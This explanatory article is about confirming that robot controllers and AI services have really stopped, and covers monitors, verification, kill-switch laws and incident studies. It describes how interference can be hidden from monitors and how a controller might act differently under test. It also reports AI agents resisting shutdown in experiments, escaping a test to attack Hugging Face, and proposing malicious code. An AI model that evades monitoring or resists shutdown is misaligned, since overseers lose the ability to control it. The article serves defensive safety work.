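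A backup stop that trips too easily can do more harm than the failure it guards against. Suppose, with invented figures, that a humanoid's controlled stop fails once in 10,000 times, that the monitor raises a false alarm once in 1,000 stops, and that the only backup is to cut the power. The monitor would then cause about ten unnecessary falls for every failed stop it caught. If the backup instead lowers the robot to its knees, a false alarm only causes a delay, so the monitor can use much narrower limits. Power is then cut only if kneeling fails and the robot is still moving dangerously. People nearby still have to stay at least as far away as the robot can fall.

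## What a monitor cannot establish about a controller it cannot inspect

All the checks described so far measure a machine from outside, so they work the same way whether a short program or a large neural network controls it, which is their main advantage when the controller is opaque. For the same reason, they establish only what the chosen sensors and limits cover, and a more accurate sensor solves only some of the resulting problems.

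### Outputs that nobody listed

Suppose the designer of the robot arm's stop circuit considered only one hazard, the motion of the vertical axis. The factory later adds a vacuum gripper, which the network controls through an electric valve on a separate supply, and a data link, which the network uses to signal a conveyor when a part is ready. When someone presses the stop button, the contactors open, the brake holds and the encoder reads zero. A second later the gripper drops a 10 kg part, and the conveyor starts because of a message the network sent before the stop. Every signal from the stop circuit was correct, but nobody had connected the circuit to the gripper or the conveyor.

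Mathematical proofs have the same limitation. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain their method with a toy car whose position p must stay above zero. The controller sets the velocity v at least once every T seconds, and the monitor accepts a velocity only if

p + Tv > 0,

so the car can't reach zero before the next decision. The monitor also checks that the controller has not changed the position directly. But a quantity that is missing from the model is missing from the check as well. The researchers' full model covers cars in a single lane, so a swerve into the next lane would fall outside the proof.

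The best remedy is to list the machine's connections instead of the controller's possible behaviours, which nobody can list completely. An engineer can trace every wire, air hose and radio link that leaves the machine and route each one through the stop circuit. A power meter on the machine's whole supply adds a check that doesn't depend on a list. If the stopped arm normally draws 30 watts and the meter reads 35, something is still switched on.

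Tracing connections doesn't account for stored energy, such as compressed air in a hose, or for messages already sent. The conveyor therefore needs its own rule, such as running only while it receives a "ready" signal that the arm's safety unit can interrupt.

### Two states with the same readings

Engineers call a system observable if its readings over time, together with the known inputs, are enough to work out its internal state. For example, it takes two position readings a known time apart to show how fast an axis is moving. If the coupling between motor and load has broken, though, no number of readings from the motor's encoder will show where the load is.

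Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out what this means when something deliberately interferes with a system. They describe the system with linear equations:

E dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

Here x is the state, such as the levels and pressures in a water network, y is the set of readings, and u is the interference, which can affect the process, the sensors or both. The matrices A to E describe how the parts are connected. Interference is undetectable if

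y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at all times t

for some pair of starting states x₁ and x₂. In other words, normal operation from some other starting state would have produced exactly the same readings, so no calculation on the readings can tell the two apart.

Because the equations are linear, subtracting one case from the other gives a difference between the two states that changes over time but has no effect on any reading. Control engineers call this hidden movement the system's zero dynamics.

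Two water tanks give a simple example. Tank B feeds tank A through a pipe, and only A has a level sensor. Let a and b be the differences between the actual levels and their normal values, in suitable units:

da/dt = b − a + u₁

db/dt = −b + u₂

An attacker drains B through u₂ and pumps water into A through u₁. If the pump always replaces exactly what the pipe no longer delivers (u₁ = −b), a stays at zero and the sensor shows a normal level while B runs dry. Pasqualetti and colleagues give a larger example, in which an attacker steals water from a reservoir in a model of a municipal network and falsifies some of the measurements.

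They compare three kinds of monitor:

| Monitor | What it uses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Static | The readings at each moment, taken separately | All interference that affects only the process, and some that affects the sensors |
| Dynamic | The readings over time and a model of the system | Interference that produces only zero dynamics |
| Active | As for a dynamic monitor, plus test signals that it adds to the system | In the worst case, the same as a dynamic monitor |

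In a linear system, an active monitor's test signal adds the same response to the readings with or without the interference, so it can't reveal a difference that was invisible before. This result is surprising, since the brake and throttle tests described earlier rely on provoking a response.

This worst case assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and its exact state at every moment, and who can act at all the right points. Ordinary faults, such as a welded contactor or a worn brake, involve no such coordination, so tests remain a good way to find them. Tests also reveal cruder interference, such as replayed sensor recordings, which can't reproduce the response to a new test signal. Extra sensors help too. With a level sensor on tank B, the attacker would have to falsify that reading as well. Researchers still study zero-dynamics attacks intensively, according to *Analysis, detection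 and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026).

### A small pump and a 2% flow meter

Measurement error can hide a failed stop even without an attacker. Suppose a plant moves 1,000 litres of water a minute, of which one small pump supplies 10. An operator orders the pump to stop and checks the meter on the main pipe, which is accurate to 2% of the flow. The meter can be off by about 20 litres a minute, so its reading can't confirm that the pump has stopped.

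| Small pump | True flow (litres a minute) | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 990 | About 970 to 1,010 |
| Still running | 1,000 | 980 to 1,020 |

Any reading from 980 to 1,010 fits both cases. The meter works exactly as specified, but it can't show whether the pump has stopped.

Averaging many readings reduces random error but not a constant calibration error. Comparing readings from just before and just after the stop removes the constant error, as long as the other pumps keep their flow steady to well within 1%. A controller that ran all the pumps could defeat this comparison by leaving the small pump running and slowing the others by about 1% at the moment of the supposed stop, so that the flow fell by the expected 10 litres. Pasqualetti and colleagues make the related point that noise further hides an attacker's interference, as long as the interference resembles the noise.

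A meter on the small pump's own pipe solves the problem, because a 2% error on 10 litres a minute is only 0.2 litres a minute. An engineer should compare a sensor's error with the flow that would remain after a failed stop, rather than with the normal total flow. If the small pump doses a concentrated chemical, its 1% of the total flow may account for the entire hazard.

### How often a reading of "stopped" is false

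A suitable sensor can still fail together with the controller. Suppose the arm's second encoder has its own wiring, but its readings reach the operator's screen through the same network switch as the controller's messages. If a fault makes the controller flood the switch with traffic, the screen may keep showing the last value it received, which could be "stopped". The same can happen if the controller and the monitor use the same faulty software.

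The screen should show when each reading was taken and go blank if no new one arrives. Before the machine enters service, an engineer can switch off or overload each shared part in turn while the axis moves slowly. Each time, the screen must show either the movement or a fault.

The effect of a shared cause on the evidence is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of stops that fail and m the share of failed stops that the sensor misses. If the sensor always reads "stopped" after a successful stop, the share of false readings among all readings of "stopped" is

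fm / (fm + 1 − f).

If 1 stop in 1,000 fails and the sensor misses 1% of the failures, about 1 such reading in 100,000 is false, close to the figure calculated earlier for a separate sensor. If a shared cause makes the sensor miss half of the failures, the result is

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.999) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000.

| Failed stops that the sensor misses | False readings of "stopped" |
|---|---|
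| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The bottom row gives the operator's risk of being wrong without any sensor, and a sensor that misses half of the failures only halves that risk. In the 6% row, a shared cause accounts for just 5% of the failed stops and makes the sensor miss all of them, while the sensor misses 1% of the rest. False readings are then about six times as common as they would be if the sensor missed 1% of all failed stops. The earlier calculation with β showed that redundant contactors lose most of their benefit in the same way.

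The 1% figure also needs evidence. If engineers deliberately cause 300 failed stops and the sensor detects all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such failures. But the result covers only the kinds of failure they thought to test.

### Controllers that react to monitoring

These failure rates apply to everyday use only if stops fail there in the same way as in the tests. This is usually a fair assumption for a contactor, because being tested doesn't affect whether its contacts weld or open. But a trained controller's output depends on its inputs, which may differ between a test and normal work. During a test, the arm might run at reduced speed with an empty gripper while a technician stands in view of the camera. A network could stop the arm reliably under those conditions and fail to stop it in normal work.

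Training can make this worse even if the network has nothing like a motive. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm if the axis moves faster than 2 mm/s after a stop, and engineers retrain the network after every alarm. The retraining discourages fast drift but not drift just below the limit, so the monitor misses a growing share of the remaining failures. In the formula above, m rises towards 100%, and a reading of "stopped" becomes wrong almost as often as the stop fails. If the network behaves differently outside tests, nobody knows that failure rate either.

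Language models interfered with attempts to shut them down in several experiments, but the settings were artificial. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the evidence is too limited to predict resistance to shutdown in catastrophic situations.

Engineers can make the measured rates more trustworthy by keeping the monitor's readings and limits out of the network's inputs and training data. They can also use a second instrument to check real stops chosen at random during production. If nothing the network receives differs during these checks, the checked stops are a fair sample of all stops. About 3,000 checked stops without a failure would support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

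But it is hard to be sure that nothing differs. The second instrument might cast a shadow in the camera's view or delay the next cycle by a few milliseconds. The sample also becomes much less useful each time someone retrains the network.

### Later restarts and unknown reasons

A reading of "stopped" applies only to the moment the sensor took it. The Cruise car was at rest for a twentieth of a second before it moved again. A robot arm could stand still for an hour and then resume an unfinished job when someone closes the guard door. The strongest protection for people who have to work under the arm is to switch off its main power supply and padlock the switch, keeping the only key with them. Software cannot then restore the power. However, the padlock secures only that machine and does not stop copies of a program running on other servers.

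The reading doesn't show why the machine stopped either. Suppose a neural network is meant to stop the arm when its camera shows a person approaching, and it does so in 200 out of 200 tests. If all the testers wore yellow vests, the network may have learned to react to vests. The arm would be equally still whether the network had reacted to the person or the vest, so even perfect sensors on the arm couldn't distinguish the two.

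Pasqualetti and colleagues similarly prove that a monitor may detect interference but be unable to identify its source, because interference at a different set of points would give the same readings. An attacker needs fewer points to hide the source than to hide the interference itself. If interference at some set of 2k points can go undetected, an attacker can use half of those points, and the monitor can't tell which half.

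Engineers can vary the tests, for example by repeating them without vests, but this rules out one explanation at a time, and there may be others nobody has considered. To find out what the network responds to in general, someone has to examine the network itself.

### What inspection could add

Neural-network verification is the most rigorous form of inspection. A verification tool receives the network, a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that violates it. Ordinary testing can't provide such a proof because it samples only a finite number of cases. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry widely uses such sampling because it works with large systems, but that it gives no formal guarantee.

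For the robot arm, it would be useful to prove that the network commands zero speed whenever its stop input is on, whatever the camera and other sensors show. A proof would make the network's "stopped" message more credible, but it would not show that the contactors had opened. Someone would also still have to establish that the network running on the machine was the one that had been verified.

Size is the main obstacle to verifying a neural network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of an annual competition that gives a good picture of what verification tools can attempt. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier with only 18 problems in the competition, and its inclusion doesn't show that any tool solved them. The vision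 transformers, which use the same basic architecture as modern language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They were deliberately kept small by their designers and classified only about 60% of the images correctly.

By comparison, the largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 language model, has 405 billion parameters. That is nearly 3,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than 5 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

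The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, but many of the problems were narrow. For the vision transformers, a tool had to prove that the classification of one image stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range. Proofs can also take too long, even on networks much smaller than a language model. While preparing another set of problems, a researcher gave the same tool 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties of image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994, even though he had trained the classifiers with a method meant to make their robustness provable.

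The tools also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-place tool, and one for the winner. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want tools to supply proofs with their positive answers, so that others don't have to trust the tool.

A controller is harder to verify than a classifier because each output changes the next input, so a verification tool has to follow the network and the machine together over many steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett write in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that the best solvers do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems. They tested their own tool on 12 standard problems, whose controllers ranged from two layers of 25 units to two layers of 256. It certified six of the eight specifications that were true. The layer sizes imply that the largest controller in those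 six had about 21,000 parameters. The tool failed on a quadrotor whose controller was less than half that size, so verification can fail even for a small network if the machine's motion is complicated.

Akinwande and colleagues also studied a car that uses an image-processing network and has to brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells, and for 3,868 of them could neither prove the car safe nor find a collision in simulation. Akinwande's team settled 1,116 of these, which left 2,752, or more than a quarter of the total. The proofs cover only artificial images, because a second network generated the camera's view based on the car's distance from the obstacle.

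Verification could therefore already help with small controllers, such as the 769-parameter network that balanced the pendulum, but it is far from able to show how a large language model will respond to every possible stop command.

One method in the braking study calculates whether the car would stop before the obstacle even if the network never applied the brakes. If it would, the cell is safe whatever the network does, so the method doesn't need to analyze the network.

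### A stop path that the controller cannot reach

Safety engineers argue that people can stop a motor without understanding the network that controls it, as long as the network cannot influence the device that cuts the current. A motor without current produces no torque, whatever the network outputs or why.

If the toy car is 10 metres from zero and its controller acts at least every half second, the monitor can accept any velocity above −20 m/s. It rejects any other velocity and uses a fallback instead, as in the Simplex architecture. Prebet and colleagues proved that, in their model of highway driving, a car under such a monitor does not collide with the car ahead or behind, however long the journey.

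The argument also avoids part of the limit on detecting interference. In Pasqualetti's equations, the interference u keeps acting on the process during monitoring. Opening the contactor removes that input for the motor. A sensor then only has to show that the contactor has opened and the load is at rest, rather than detect a hidden action by a controller that can still drive the axis.

The reply is convincing, but only under these conditions:

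- **Coverage:** every output that could do harm passes through the stop path, including grippers, valves and data links.
- **Separation:** the controller can't change the path's program, limits, wiring or power supply, either directly or through a shared network.
- **Trigger:** a person or device can decide to stop the machine without relying on information from the controller.
- **Safe result:** the machine is safe after the path has acted, and the path acts quickly enough even if the controller issues the worst possible command beforehand.
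- **Confirmation:** regular tests exercise the path, and a sensor outside the controller's reach shows the result.
- **Hold:** the controller can't restore the power or get another device to do so.

These conditions depend on the controller's connections rather than its motives, and engineers are much better at checking connections. They have to repeat the check whenever someone adds a device or a network link. It is also easy to overlook what prompts an operator to press the stop button, because the stop path itself may work perfectly. If the operator decides by reading a status page that the controller writes, a working button may go unused.

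The safe result also depends on physical assumptions. The highway proof assumes a minimum braking deceleration and a maximum reaction time, so it doesn't cover a car whose brakes are too worn to reach that deceleration. When Prebet and colleagues compared their model with the simulator in which the networks had learned to drive, they found inconsistencies between the two and numerous cases of unsafe behaviour.

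The fixed robot arm can meet all six conditions if its brake works and the factory connects the gripper and conveyor to the stop circuit. A drone in flight can't meet them by cutting its power. It needs a separate landing controller that the network can't alter, and engineers have to understand and test that controller instead of the network.

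## Confirming that an AI service in a data centre has been shut down, 2026

An AI service may run as thousands of copies on servers in several data centres, so no single contactor can cut the power to all of them, as one can for the robot arm's motor. The service may also include agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools and can leave unfinished work in other companies' systems. In 2026, the government of California and members of the US Congress proposed "kill switches" for such services, so someone will have to determine whether a shutdown has worked.

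### Many servers, and work already handed over

Two contactors in series stop the arm if either opens. With servers it is the other way round, because the service has stopped only when every copy has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service runs as 2,000 copies and that the shutdown of each fails independently once in 10,000 times. The chance that at least one copy keeps running is

1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 0.18,

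or more than 1 in 6. The operator therefore needs a full list of the copies, and the list should come from somewhere other than the service itself.

Stopping every copy of an agent doesn't end the work it has passed on. A queue may hold jobs that another program will run later. A second agent may hold credentials (the keys and tokens that give software access to other systems). A bank or supplier may have received an instruction that it will carry out even after the agent has stopped.

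The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at any time. It warns that, besides stopping the agent's process, they may have to restrict its network access and interrupt its communication with the servers that run the model.

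Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC counts access keys, permissions granted by users and sessions that are already open as part of an agent's potential "blast radius". The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. Both measures also make a stop easier to confirm. If an agent works under an employee's login, nobody can tell from the log which of the two was active. Short-lived credentials help because the company knows when a token that expires after 15 minutes stopped working for new requests.

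### A payment that outlives the agent

An opinion article in Gulf News points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. Suppose a company's purchasing agent handles an invoice for €48,000 (the amounts and times are invented):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent sends a payment instruction to the company's payment platform, which will forward it to the bank at 14:30 |
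| 14:01 | The agent schedules a job to resend the instruction at 14:20 unless the agent has recorded a receipt |
| 14:02 | The agent asks a second agent to update the supplier's details and gives it a token valid for one hour |
| 14:03 | An operator halts the first agent, and the dashboard shows "halted" |

The dashboard is correct, but the bank will still receive the instruction at 14:30, and the second agent can change records until 15:02. The halt may also cause a second payment, because the agent can no longer record a receipt, so the scheduled job will resend the instruction. The supplier will then get €96,000 unless the platform recognises the duplicate.

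To confirm the stop, the operator needs records from several organisations or departments:

| What to check | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the agent's process ended everywhere? | List of running processes and virtual machines | Cloud provider |
| Is the model still answering its requests? | Inference log, a record of requests and answers | Model provider |
| Are any jobs waiting? | Contents of the queue and the schedule | Operator of the queue service |
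| Do its credentials still work? | List of valid tokens and log of their use | Identity service, and each system that accepts the tokens |
| Is the second agent still making changes? | Change history of the supplier database | Database administrator |
| Can anyone still stop the payment? | Status of the instruction | Payment platform until 14:30, then the bank |
| Has the money moved? | Account entries | Bank |

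Because of the deadlines, the operator should first ask the payment platform to hold everything from this agent, including the original instruction and the repeat. The operator should then cancel the scheduled job and revoke the second agent's token. A reply of "cancellation requested" from the platform only acknowledges the request. A bank record at 14:35 showing no instruction from the agent would be better evidence.

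Stopping the software doesn't reverse a payment the bank has already made, so the company has to ask for a refund. Staff also have to correct any wrong entries in the supplier's record. They should copy the agent's logs before deleting its servers, because the logs may contain the only complete list of what it sent. The NCSC recommends making such logs immutable where possible.

### Who can cut what

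Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort possible shut-off points into levels, from the hardware and buildings to the software and communications that let an AI system act. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with technical control of its shut-off points. They are not necessarily the AI system's developers.

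Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. A network operator can block a single address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Blocking an account or an address may be enough to stop a malicious customer of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader switches and more coordination. In the payment example, the narrow action is to hold one agent's instructions, and the broad one is to disconnect the payment platform, which would also stop wage payments.

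The owner of a shutdown switch often also holds the record of whether it worked. If a cloud provider overlooks a group of servers, its list of stopped servers may not reveal the mistake. It would therefore be sensible to check a shutdown at one level against a record from another, for example by comparing the cloud provider's report with the network operator's traffic data.

Some kill switches already exist as products. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary. It can halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company claims that the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, but no such product can block a credential that it doesn't know about.

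Other proposals put the switch in the chip. In an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each data-centre chip could stop unless it receives a message every minute. This is the same fail-safe principle as in the stop circuit, where a broken wire stops the machine. An inspector could also infer from a missing message that the chip could not have been working, provided that nobody had tampered with it. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for chips in 2024. According to Axios, the think tank acknowledges that today's versions would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

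### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Data-centre operator or electricity supplier | Copies elsewhere, small workloads, instructions already sent |
| Network traffic | Cloud provider, network operator or the company's own security staff | Work inside one server, connections outside the monitored network, the content of encrypted messages |
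| Inference logs | Model provider | Copies of the model on other servers, scripts that run without the model |
| Credential use | Identity service and the systems that accept the credentials | Unknown keys, sessions that nobody rechecks, actions already authorised |
| On-site inspection | Inspectors, if the operator or the law lets them in | Other sites, a restart after the visit, software that the inspectors can't examine |

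Power draw is hard for software to fake, but the meter has to be close to the servers. Suppose a data centre draws 20 megawatts, its main meter is accurate to 0.5%, and one AI server uses 10 kilowatts. The meter's error is 100 kilowatts, so ten servers could keep running without clearly affecting the reading. Meters on individual racks would solve this, but another customer's job may start on the same servers and keep the reading high. Power draw is also of little use for checking an agent that calls a model in another building, because the agent's own program uses hardly any electricity.

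Network traffic can reveal unexpected activity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that on 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff found that an AI agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project on GitHub, and they stopped all related evaluations. Stopping the evaluations could not withdraw the proposal, and only GitHub's own record could show whether it was still open.

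Inference logs contain the most detail, but they come from the company whose shutdown is in question, and somebody has to interpret them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses AI to look for sabotage by other AI. Axios reports that in ten trials this monitoring caught only eight of 40 specially designed simulated attacks every time and never caught 20 of the others. A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped.

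The target of an intrusion by AI agents may be unable to confirm that the agents have stopped, as happened at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got out to the internet, and about 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could check its own servers for further activity, but it could not establish that the agents had stopped running, because it didn't know whose they were.

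Good evidence would combine records held by different organisations, so that no single administrator account could alter them all. The operator can also test the shutdown by sending the service a request and trying a revoked credential, both of which should fail. A refused request shows only that outside access has ended, since the model could still be running for internal users.

The checks have to continue for as long as leftover work could start. In the payment example, this is at least until the second agent's token expires at 15:02. Waiting is impractical for a job scheduled for next month, so somebody has to read the schedule.

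### The AI Kill Switch Act

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would add government verification to a company's own report. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026, with support from both parties. The text before U.S. Congress, in the sponsor's print of 13 July, covers companies that meet all of these conditions:

- They operate an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, or a system that incorporates one.
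- They make it available to others through a hosted service or similar interface.
- Together with their affiliates, they had at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year. Companies would need the technical ability to stop the system's inference (its processing of requests), cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down.

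An emergency order requires a "covered incident". This could be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism also counts, as does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. After such an incident:

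1. The Secretary may order action proportionate to the incident.
2. The company preserves the model's parameters and its telemetry (automatically recorded operating data), notifies operators and users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
3. The Secretary verifies compliance by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review".

This improves on relying on the company's word. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo-app company Everalbum to delete models trained on photographs it had collected without proper consent. According to Perez, the order depended on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted them, and outsiders can't readily confirm a deletion because anyone with access can copy a model quickly.

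But the word "or" lets the Secretary rely on telemetry alone, which might come from the company's own servers. The bill also sets no deadline for the verification. The company must preserve the model's parameters, so someone could restart the model after the inspectors leave. A single inspection therefore could not show that the shutdown would last.

The bill excludes incidents that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment but does not define structured testing. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, so a company could argue that a similar attack falls outside the emergency power. The definition should depend on whether the effects stay inside the test environment.

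The maximum civil penalty is $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the section on emergency orders. But a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception gives companies a reason to fix a faulty switch, but it might also excuse a company whose switch failed in an emergency.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, lists two later federal bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST, the US standards institute, develop standards for controlling agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September. On 12 November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch requirements as proposals.

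### California's order and recommendations

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 that asked for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced AI models. The order calls for ongoing independent verification that the mechanisms are effective, according to Financial Express. It did not itself require companies to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required some developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly.

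The order's demand for ongoing verification matters because companies keep changing their deployments. If a company rents servers in a new data centre the week after a test, the result doesn't cover them. A full test would interrupt the service for everyone, so companies will probably prefer to shut down one group of servers at a time. Like the partial-stroke test of a valve, this leaves a full shutdown untested. It can't show whether work moves to the remaining servers or whether the last group stops.

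A panel of four experts delivered its recommendations in November. CalMatters reports that they would:

- let state officials order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system
- require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down in an emergency
- have the state license independent auditors and revoke the licences of those who lose their independence or lack expertise
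- shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours

The panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. An auditor who depends on a company for future work may be reluctant to report that a shutdown failed.

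These recommendations are not law. State legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

### How often a usable stop existed

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance and excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, leaving 1,213.

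| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something or someone stopped the system | 241 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| The technology to stop it existed, but nobody had the authority to use it or require its use | 506 |
| The technology to stop it was missing | 126 |

The system was not stopped in 972 incidents (80%). A usable way to stop it existed in about 48% of the incidents, but people used it in fewer than half of those. Financial Express mistakenly reported the 80% as the share of incidents with no usable way to stop the system.

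Built-in technical cutoffs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest. Missing authority was the more common gap overall, but not for systems that acted with considerable independence. Where a stop for such a system was possible but absent, the missing element was legal in only 14% of cases. A law granting the power to order a shutdown may therefore do little for agents unless someone also builds the means to carry it out.

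The figures on usable stops are less certain than those on what stopped the system. The two language models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of incidents, compared with 80% for what had stopped the system. Perez checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed and corrected five, so agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though the sample was small and not random. The database contains only public reports, so it may miss incidents that companies halted early. The study was mainly about what stopped a system and what could have, rather than how anyone confirmed that it had stopped.

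### Objections to a kill switch

One objection is that nobody can build what the term describes. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that local shutdown is probably technically trivial, since "you literally unplug a cable", but that global shutdown would be almost impossible. A-Team Insight similarly says of UK proposals that a distributed service may keep running elsewhere after one data centre closes. This is a strong objection to any claim that a model has stopped everywhere, especially if others hold copies. It is much weaker against a shutdown order that names the servers, accounts and credentials it covers, because inspectors can check each one.

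AI agents might also interfere with a shutdown. According to Financial Express, they did so in 38.3% of multi-agent runs in artificial experiments with 17 models. The stop path therefore has to be one the agents can't access, as with the robot arm.

A working switch can also be misused. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the government pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the need for the order. It could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the many users the order did not cover. Full access to the public model did not return until 1 July.

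The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection against a wrongful order, but the process is slow. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during the review. The Secretary then has five days to respond, and if there is no response, the request is treated as refused. The company can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Hospitals or utilities that depend on the model could be without it for a week before the company gets an answer. The bill requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of switching to a backup or an earlier version.

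Waiting for certainty can also cause harm. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a rule for severe alerts: staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This sensibly makes pausing the default when nobody knows whether the alert is real. But in the payment example, an alert at 14:00 could lead to a pause at 14:30, just as the instruction reaches the bank. An agent that can move money needs an automatic hold on its payments from the moment of the alert.

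Vermeer's most serious objection is that companies have little reason to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown loses them business. That loss also gives a company a reason to shut down as little as possible and report that it has complied. Its own confirmation is therefore least reliable when the shutdown is most expensive, which is when the government most needs measurements from someone else.
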